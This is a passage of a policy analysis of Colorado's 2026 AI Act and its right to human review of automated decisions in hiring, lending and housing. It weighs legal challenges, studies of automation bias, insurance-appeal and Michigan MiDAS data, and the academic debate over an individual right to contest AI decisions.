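The Justice Department objected mainly to the 2024 Act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, fearing that developers would have to alter their systems' outputs to produce results the state preferred. The General Assembly has since repealed that duty, so the objection hardly applies to the 2026 Act. A reviewer who rereads a résumé does not have to favor anyone because of race or sex, and the software can produce the same scores as before.

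A free speech challenge could still target the requirements that developers describe their tools' limitations and deployers explain the software's role in a decision. But courts usually give states more leeway to make companies disclose plain facts about their own products or services. A federal court refused xAI an injunction against a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Colorado is in a different federal circuit, so the ruling on that appeal won't bind its courts, but they may find the reasoning persuasive.

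The duty to offer human review mostly regulates a business's conduct rather than its speech. For example, rereading a lease application is not speech, even if the landlord must then write to the tenant with the result.

The Commerce Clause is the more relevant of xAI's two grounds, because it can apply to any duty on business. Courts rarely strike down a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike just because it costs outside businesses money. Colorado's law requires a bank in New York to train reviewers for its Colorado customers, but it requires the same of a bank in Denver.

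The exemption for health care providers covers only those located in Colorado. A Texas clinic could argue that this favors local providers, which is what the Commerce Clause is most likely to forbid. xAI is badly placed to make that argument because it does not run a clinic. Even if a clinic won, a court could remove the distinction between local and out-of-state providers and still require employers, landlords and lenders to offer review.

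xAI may have trouble showing that the new Act harms it at all. The duty to review falls on deployers, and a developer that does not offer its chatbot for consequential decisions has little to comply with. xAI would have a stronger case if it sold Grok to employers for screening applicants, or used such a tool on its own applicants in Colorado.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set up a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly overriding state AI laws. It didn't cancel any of them. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override one.

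The administration has been slow to take account of Colorado's changes. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, it issued another proposal against state AI laws, and the proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A federal measure that targets that ban would not affect the right to human review.

In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill probably wouldn't affect a duty to reread a rejected application, because that duty concerns the use of AI rather than its development. A developer might argue that the documentation requirements target development, and if it won,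 reviewers would know less about the software whose decisions they were checking. The bill was not law in early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the Colorado Act starts to apply, the bill's supporters would have to introduce it again.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older federal statute, could affect some deployers sooner. It prevents states from adding certain requirements for businesses that turn people down because of a credit report. A lender could argue that this overrides part of Colorado's adverse outcome disclosure. The argument is much weaker against human review, because the federal act regulates the notice of a refusal, not the lender's reconsideration of it. If the lender won on the disclosure, some borrowers would still have a right to human review, but no one would be required to tell them about it.

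## Whether human reviewers correct a system's errors

Suppose the payroll employer's reviewer opens the applicant's file and sees her score of 41 before anything else. The second page of her résumé shows six years of payroll work, but the reviewer skims only the first page, finds nothing that contradicts the score and confirms the rejection. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to overlook or discount information that contradicts it.

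Another reviewer might distrust software in general but accept the 41 because the applicant is 58 and the reviewer believes that older clerks are slow with new programs. Following a system's advice when it fits one's own views or stereotypes is called selective adherence. A warning that the software makes mistakes might help the first reviewer but would do little for the second, who already ignores advice that conflicts with their views.

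According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for their decisions. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is meant to create good conditions for review, so its effectiveness depends partly on whether those conditions reduce automation bias.

### Screening résumés with biased recommendations

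*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, analyzed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened résumés online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth plainly lacked the qualifications. The researchers chose the first four work histories because earlier raters had judged them about equally good.

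Participants first chose candidates without a recommendation, then with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial preference the researchers controlled. For well-paid jobs such as sales engineer, participants who saw no recommendation favored the white candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modeled on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, the rate was 75%, almost identical to the AI's own 74%.

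Participants' opinions of the AI did not consistently protect them from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by about 4 percentage points when a severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

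The payroll reviewer has an easier task than these participants had. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants who followed the AI did not pass over a better one, and no single screen contained a mistake to catch. Letting a recommendation break a tie is less careless than ignoring six years of experience. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few had much at stake. In 345 of the original 2,300 trials, they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, so some were probably reading very little. The researchers excluded those trials.

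### Professionals who often ignored the advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

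The applicants were real people. Those seeking "jobs" had done a timed addition task, and those seeking "loans" had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well or repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone, and another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that did not.

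The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

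The advice still changed the overall results. Professionals who worked alone tended to favor women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which strongly favored men. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), a policy unit of the Commission, concluded in its account of the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

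The researchers also concluded that professionals showed selective adherence, overriding the fair AI to favor the applicants they preferred. Their analysis only weakly supports this, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants were readier to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and the researchers found no automation bias. If that holds for hiring, a prejudiced reviewer will defer to a colleague's low opinion of an applicant as readily as to a low score from software, so removing the software would not solve the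 problem.

### Checking figures and advice from AI

A hiring decision rarely has a provably right answer, so researchers have also given people outputs that contained definite errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers labeled each figure on screen as an AI's output, but they had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task.

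Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognize only by applying the rules printed at the bottom of the screen. By analogy, a lender's reviewer would probably notice that the software recorded an income of $45,000 as $54,000, but would be more likely to miss that it counted a debt the lender's own policy excludes.

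People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also changed more figures that were already right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy hardly changed (68%, against 66% without the requirement). An employer that makes reviewers justify reversals in writing, but not confirmations, gives them the same reason to leave decisions alone. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft avoided this by requiring written reasons for both.

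Expertise does not reliably protect people from a system's errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Some received sound suggestions, while others received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those exposed to the errors reasoned significantly worse. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but physicians who rarely see errors may have less reason to look for them.

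Better displays may not make reviewers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants using an existing display that listed every step missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A person reviewing an adverse decision on a well-designed screen might likewise write a more confident refusal without deciding more accurately.

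### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

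For a time, a fault caused the software to read some facts in the county's records as zero. This closely resembles the payroll case, in which the software recorded no payroll experience for someone with six years of it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

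Staff investigated 66% of all cases the software flagged for mandatory investigation. They investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake and overrode the software in the other 43%, even though overrides required a supervisor's approval.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed real danger, because the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

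But staff showed no similar skill at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. This matters for an appeal because a score that overstates risk exposes a family to an unnecessary investigation, much as a faulty credit score leads to an unnecessary refusal. Hotline staff have good reason to investigate when in doubt. A lender's reviewer may also lean toward refusing, since a bad loan is easier to trace to the reviewer than a good loan the bank never made.

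De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the original call, could look up the correct facts in the county's records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they studied past decisions. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the right ones. The researchers wondered whether staff hired after the software arrived would do as well, and the same doubt applies to recruiters who have never screened applicants without a ranked list.

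### Judges who override, and Green's critique

Overriding a system is useful only if the person's decision is better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness.

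These results suggest that whether review corrects errors depends a good deal on who conducts it. A business seldom has a record of reviewers' past accuracy to help it choose among them. An employer, for example, never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he wrote, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results.

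The hotline study is evidence against the first part of this argument, at least where staff have good information of their own. The second part is harder to dismiss in Colorado, where in 2026 the General Assembly removed the duty to assess systems for discrimination but kept human review. If legislators expected review to catch what the assessments were meant to catch, Green's warning applies to them. It applies less to someone who sees review only as a way to correct a mistake in one applicant's case.

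### A first decision is not an appeal

Most of these studies test people who make a first decision while seeing a score or recommendation. None tests a second person who receives a refusal along with an objection from the person refused. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish review before a decision takes effect from review on appeal, and their experiment tested the first. The supervisors in Allegheny County come closest because they reviewed other people's decisions. But they checked staff who wanted to disagree with the software, whereas the payroll reviewer checks a recruiter who agreed with it. The families also had no part in the process.

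The studies are therefore most relevant to the person who makes the original decision. That person's independent analysis can exempt an employer from the review duty in Colorado and from the ADMT rules in California. Wilson and colleagues' participants had complete résumés and full power to choose, but their choices still followed the AI's. Brookings' later article *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argued that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short for this reason. Proof that a manager had an applicant's résumé is thus weak evidence that the manager used it independently.

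An appeal differs from a first decision in ways that could make the reviewer better or worse at finding errors. The payroll applicant can write, "Your record omits page two of my résumé," which tells the reviewer where to look. The reviewer also handles a few contested files instead of hundreds of routine ones. But the reviewer knows that the software and a colleague have already rejected the applicant, and may assume that people who appeal are just unhappy about losing.

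A large employer could test its own reviewers fairly cheaply by adding fictitious refusals with known errors to their work. It could include a letter from the supposed applicant in half of them and compare how many errors the reviewers found with and without the letter.

### Colorado's conditions against the evidence

Of Colorado's conditions, access to primary evidence has the best support. The hotline staff could correct wrong scores because they had information from outside the software. The résumé and emissions experiments show that access to evidence is not enough by itself, but a reviewer without it has almost no chance of finding a faulty input. This is another reason to doubt the August draft's store card example, in which the reviewer only had to confirm that the software was working.

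The evidence for telling reviewers about the system's limitations is weaker. The researchers at the Joint Research Centre warned professionals that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. The professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. A specific warning such as "this software often misses text in two-column résumés" may work better than a general one such as "this software may be biased," because it gives the payroll reviewer something to check.

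The effect of training is hard to judge because researchers have tested different kinds. The physicians were still swayed by bad advice after 20 hours of instruction, but every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status. Their choices shifted away from the usual stereotypes by up to 13%, although the comparisons between particular groups were not statistically significant. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

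The emissions experiment and the hotline study both suggest that reviewers need training in the decision itself. People in the emissions experiment missed errors when they did not understand the rules, while the hotline staff already knew how to judge a case without a score. A reviewer of mortgage refusals probably needs practice in reading bank statements more than a course on how machine learning works. The August draft called for knowledge of both the field and the system, which seems right, but most of the training time should go to the field.

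Formal authority also helps only up to a point. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without a recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, although the judges could decide either way. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing what a judge risks by making a decision, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can probably share the blame if it goes wrong.

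A bank reviewer may find it safer to uphold a refusal than to reverse it. If she upholds it, she can cite the software and her colleague in her defense, but if she reverses it and the borrower defaults, she may have to take the blame alone. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The August draft's protections against retaliation and steering by management respond to this weakness in human review, but they cannot remove a reviewer's loyalty to her employer.

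Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Lists by human recruiters were fairer to both sexes than lists by AI alone. More deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results, though research does not show exactly how long a review should take. These findings concern fairness between groups and don't show whether recruiters caught mistakes.

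In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them, but without that adjustment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. Four minutes for five résumés, as in the Washington experiment, is clearly too little for an appeal. But once reviewers have had time to read the file properly, more time may do little to improve their accuracy.

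These studies provide the least evidence about independence from the first decision-maker, since hardly any of them involved a second person. They do support another kind of independence, in which reviewers form a view before seeing the score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most participants who were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This approach suits a single appeal, though it is too slow for thousands of routine decisions.

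Colorado requires the reviewer to have information about the output but does not specify the order in which the reviewer must consider the material. An employer could therefore give its reviewer the résumés first, ask for a provisional decision in writing, and only then reveal the score of 41. The reviewer would still know from the start that the applicant was appealing a rejection, but would not know her score. If the provisional and final decisions differed, the record would also show how much the score had mattered.

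### Whether the software is the better judge

Even a careful and independent reviewer may be less accurate than the software. If so, human review could replace good decisions with bad ones, harming other applicants or the lender's customers. The bail study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both support this objection. In the experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but this result calls for some caution because the researchers trained the AI on the same pool of applicants the professionals judged and did not test it on a separate group.

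*Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments that compared ways of choosing finalists. Finalists chosen with information from AI-conducted interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. Interviews provide information that résumés lack, so part of this advantage may come from knowing more about the candidates rather than from better judgment by the AI.

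The objection is at its strongest if people review every decision. Suppose that 5% of a landlord's software refusals are wrong. A reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong refusals but also mistakenly reverses 10% of the sound ones. Now suppose instead that the reviewer sees only refusals that tenants contest, and that 40% of those are wrong because tenants with a real grievance are likelier to object. Per 1,000 reviews, the results are:

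| | All refusals, 5% wrong | Contested refusals, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 | 320 |
| Sound refusals reversed by mistake | 95 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 105 | 140 |

The same reviewer more than doubles the number of wrong decisions in the first case and cuts it by almost two-thirds in the second. At these success and failure rates, review improves accuracy when more than about 11% of the refusals reviewed are wrong. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can therefore still be useful on appeal if the people who appeal have better cases than average.

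An appeal can also bring in facts the software never had, such as a letter clearing a tenant of noise complaints. Even if the landlord's software predicts rent payments better than any manager given the same data, that is no reason to trust its prediction once the data turn out to be wrong. The hotline study shows that people can use such information in real decisions, even when the screen shows a misleading score.

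This reply does not cover every appeal. Some applicants have an accurate file and nothing to add, and ask only for a person to take a more generous view. The reviewer has the same information as the software and may well predict less accurately. There may still be reasons to listen, for instance if the score relies on something an employer should not hold against anyone. But if the only question is whether a borrower with known income and debts will repay, a reviewer should depart from a well-tested model only for a specific reason. Colorado's standard allows this approach.

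## What review of single cases can and cannot do

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if someone asks for a review. Nobody can count requests in Colorado before 2027, but American health insurers already report how many people appeal and how many win.

### Who appeals a health insurance denial

Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance program for older Americans, needs the insurer's approval in advance for some kinds of care, such as chemotherapy. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, while about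 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

Appeals are much rarer in the marketplace plans that people buy through HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed roughly one in 320, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). About a third of those appeals succeeded. The claims were bills for care that patients had already received, and insurers often denied them for administrative reasons such as a duplicate form, so many of the denials were probably not worth appealing.

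In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of advance approval in Medicare Advantage and 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 67% covers only non-urgent requests at the largest companies, so it does not prove that insurers became stricter after 2024.

None of these figures separates automated decisions from human ones. They also don't show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document missing from the original request, so the insurer's first answer may have been reasonable. But even if only 10% of the unchallenged Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, that would be about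 360,000 mistakes, nearly the number of decisions that appeals changed.

Many people do not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Colorado's disclosure should help, since it must include information about human review. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, though, and so may have less reason to appeal than a patient who needs an operation.

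Colorado's reviewers may also reverse fewer decisions than Medicare Advantage insurers do, because a Colorado employer's decision doesn't go to an outside reviewer. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

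Michigan's experience with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) is strong evidence that people who do not appeal may still have valid complaints. The state used this software from October 2013 to August 2015 to find fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits.

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. WKAR (2017) reported about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the findings reviewed. Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, had been through an appeal.

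Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) described the earlier review that produced this figure, which covered only some of the cases. A reversal also does not mean that the person was entitled to all the money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The lack of intent still mattered a great deal, because a fraud finding could cost someone up to four times the disputed amount.

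Michigan's auditor general found that many people accused of fraud never received a notice, and that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016). People had thirty days to contest a finding. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that some people who missed the deadline lost wages or tax refunds, and that many of those who later sued lost their homes. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, more than eight years after the state stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

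MiDAS was an extreme case, and few employers would keep software that was wrong 70% of the time. But most of the findings that nobody appealed were also wrong, so a small number of requests for review does not prove that a landlord's or lender's software works.

### How many mistakes review corrects

Suppose a large employer's software rejects 3,000 applicants in a year, 600 of whom should have had an interview. A tenth of the rejected applicants ask for human review, and those wrongly rejected are as likely to ask as the rest. The employer therefore receives 300 requests, 60 of them from people it wrongly rejected. If its reviewers catch half of these errors, they correct 30 wrongful rejections and the other 570 remain in place.

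The results change as follows if one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Requests | Wrong rejections reviewed | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60 | 30 | 570 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 300 | 60 | 48 | 552 |
| Reviewers catch every error | 300 | 60 | 60 | 540 |
| 20% of rejected applicants ask | 600 | 120 | 60 | 540 |
| 50% ask | 1,500 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
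| Everyone asks | 3,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 30% of the wrongly rejected ask, and 5% of the rest | 300 | 180 | 90 | 510 |
| The software wrongly rejects half as many people | 270 | 30 | 15 | 285 |

Doubling the share of applicants who request review would correct as many additional errors as doubling the share of errors that reviewers catch. But reviewers who already catch half the errors can at most double that share, while the number of requests could rise tenfold. An employer that wants review to correct more errors should therefore start by making the right to review easy to find and use.

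More requests also mean more work. If half of the rejected applicants asked for review and each review took fifteen minutes, the employer would need 375 hours, which it might argue was not commercially reasonable. Review corrects more mistakes for the same amount of work when wrongly rejected applicants are more likely than others to ask. If 30% of them ask and only 5% of the others do, the reviewers have no more work than before but correct three times as many mistakes. A disclosure such as "no payroll experience found" helps because an applicant with six years of payroll experience can see from it that she has a case, while an applicant with none can see that he probably doesn't.

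Better software helps most. If it makes half as many wrong rejections, 285 go uncorrected, which is fewer than if everyone had asked for a review, and the employer needs no extra reviewers. Corrections also fall from 30 to 15, so the number of corrected decisions is a poor measure of how well an employer treats its applicants.

### What no single file reveals

Some faults would remain even if everybody asked for review and the reviewers were excellent. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the same employer, and the two groups are equally qualified. The software rejects 200 of the men and 300 of the women. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large between groups of this size, so the software is probably faulty.

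Yet nobody can say which 100 of the 300 women it should have accepted. Each woman's file contains an ordinary reason for rejection, such as a short work history or a missing certificate, but the men's files contain the same weaknesses. If 30 of the women ask for review, the reviewer reads 30 unexceptional applications and could reasonably uphold every rejection.

The software might be subtracting points for career breaks, which more women than men take, although the breaks don't predict how well someone will do this job. If the employer knew that, it could remove the penalty, rerun the applications and see whose results changed. But it would have little reason to suspect the penalty until it compared the results for men and women. In a complicated model, there may also be several ways to close the gap, each accepting a different 100 women. The employer can't even be sure from the rates that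 100 is the right number, since the software may have scored some of the men too high.

Aggregate review can detect the gap because it compares rates across many cases. It can also show that the software makes more mistakes with two-column résumés, or that rejections jumped after an update. The impact assessments and annual discrimination checks in Colorado's 2024 Act were meant to detect such problems.

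Such a comparison needs a lot of cases. If the employer had only 20 male and 20 female applicants, the same rates would mean four rejected men and six rejected women, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also needs a fair measure of who is qualified, because real groups of applicants are rarely as evenly matched as in the example. Even with good data, auditors have to decide which differences matter. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) explains that research on software for bail decisions has proved that common measures of wrongful "high risk" labels generally cannot all be equal between groups. A tool can therefore pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another.

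### What an audit misses

Auditors who found that a landlord's software was correct for 98% of 5,000 tenants would probably approve it, even though it was wrong about 100 people. One of them might be a tenant whose file lists noise complaints that the landlord later withdrew. Auditors who check 50 files at random have a 1% chance of opening hers. She can find the mistake much more easily because she knows what happened.

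An audit may also find no fault in a prediction that is reasonable for most people but wrong for one. The man who held four jobs in five years can tell a reviewer that he lost two of them because his employers went bankrupt. An auditor would see only that the software performs well on people with records like his.

Michigan's reversals included both types of mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would have appeared to earn $500 in each of the quarter's thirteen weeks, including the weeks on benefits. An audit of the software could have found that fault without interviewing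 anyone. In another 15%, the agency changed its decision because it reached the claimant and learned something new that a software audit could not have revealed.

### The argument over an individual right

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should be able to challenge important AI decisions about themselves. It models this right on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. American proposals at the time focused on assessing whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well.

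Rights to human review differ in whether the law sets precise rules or flexible standards, and in whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. Colorado uses both rules and standards, since its 45-day deadline is a rule and "commercially reasonable" is a standard. Its right to review is almost wholly procedural. A landlord must have someone consider a tenant's evidence, but the 2026 Act does not say what evidence entitles the tenant to a new lease.

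Huq rejects the case for a right to a human decision, focusing mainly on governments that use machine learning. He takes seriously the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. But Huq argues that a rule based on her case could do more harm than good once thousands of other people use it.

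He thinks that wealth, knowledge and social class are more likely than a good case to predict who appeals. Reviewers would then see both honest applicants like Catherine Taylor and undeserving ones, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, with no easy way to tell them apart. Some of the undeserving would win, and where benefits are limited, a needier person might go without.

At the employer with 3,000 rejections, 240 of the 300 requests for review come from people whom the software rightly rejected. If reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of those rejections, they add 24 wrong decisions while correcting 30, for a net gain of only six. But if wrongly rejected people are more likely to request review, as in the table's example where 30% of them do so and only 5% of the rightly rejected do, reviewers correct 90 decisions and add only 12 wrong ones. The strength of Huq's objection therefore depends heavily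 on who asks, and a legislature can influence that by requiring clear reasons for decisions and a simple way to request review.

Huq also cites evidence that human discretion makes decisions worse. After the Supreme Court let federal judges depart more freely from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate. This is good evidence against letting people substitute their own judgment for a sound formula, but weaker evidence against having them check something with a definite answer, such as whether a background report belongs to the right Catherine Taylor.

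He also argues that new information often cannot matter, because many laws fix in advance which facts count. If a housing program excludes anyone who earns more than $75,000, an applicant's life story is irrelevant, but the official still needs the correct income.

### Whether a good system is enough

Huq says that an error in Catherine Taylor's case does not by itself prove that anyone wronged her. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which means accepting that they will convict some innocent people. He says the more important question is whether the system was flawed, and he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets ordinary industry standards of performance.

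The comparison with criminal trials has limits. A society can accept that its courts will make some mistakes without accepting that a prisoner now known to be innocent should stay in prison. Huq could reply that the law may not guarantee release even then, since the Supreme Court has not settled whether innocence alone is grounds for release under the federal Constitution. But a housing agency can correct a mistaken background check in minutes, and it is hard to see what anyone gains if the agency refuses because its software is usually right.

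His proposal also requires someone to do the measuring. Catherine Taylor could show that she was not the person in the criminal record, but not how often the screening software misidentified other people, because only the agency or its contractor holds the necessary data.

Huq warns that correcting cases one by one can preserve a bad system and delay its repair. The payroll employer could correct the decisions for the few applicants who complain about missing pages each year and never fix the software. That would be cheaper than a repair as long as few people asked for review.

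The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents Huq's position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) contrasts the legal impulse to require a human with evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transportation. Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to such arguments in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, saying that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Among Colorado's decisions, their point applies better to whether to end a family's lease in winter, which is partly a moral question, than to whether a résumé mentions payroll work.

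### Colorado's choice

Colorado's General Assembly kept human review in 2026 and dropped impact assessments, a combination that neither side of this argument supports. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well as oversight of whole systems. Huq distrusts human review and preferred improving and testing the systems, so both sides could accept impact assessments.

The choice of review over annual assessments can be defended on practical grounds. Every large deployer would have had to pay for an assessment each year, whether or not its software had a problem, while review costs money mainly when someone requests it. Deployers would also have written their own assessments, so a company that did not want to find a fault could have searched less thoroughly. Nobody knows how many wrong decisions the assessments would have prevented.

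They would not have needed to prevent many mistakes to match human review, though. In the example of 3,000 rejections, review corrected 30 of the 600 mistakes. An assessment that led the employer to prevent 5% of those mistakes would have prevented as many as review corrected, and helped people who never knew they had a complaint.

The loss is greatest for the women in the hiring example. They can still sue for discrimination, but each knows only that the employer rejected her. To suspect discrimination, they would need the rejection rates for men and women, which the 2026 Act does not require the employer to calculate. The duty to report discrimination is also gone, so the state is less likely to learn about the gap from the employer.

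### Using reversals to find faults in the system

Individual reviews could serve some of the purposes of an audit if someone studied them together. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Machine* that challenges to single decisions can help uncover systemic errors. Even Huq allows that such challenges might be useful for diagnosis, alongside audits.

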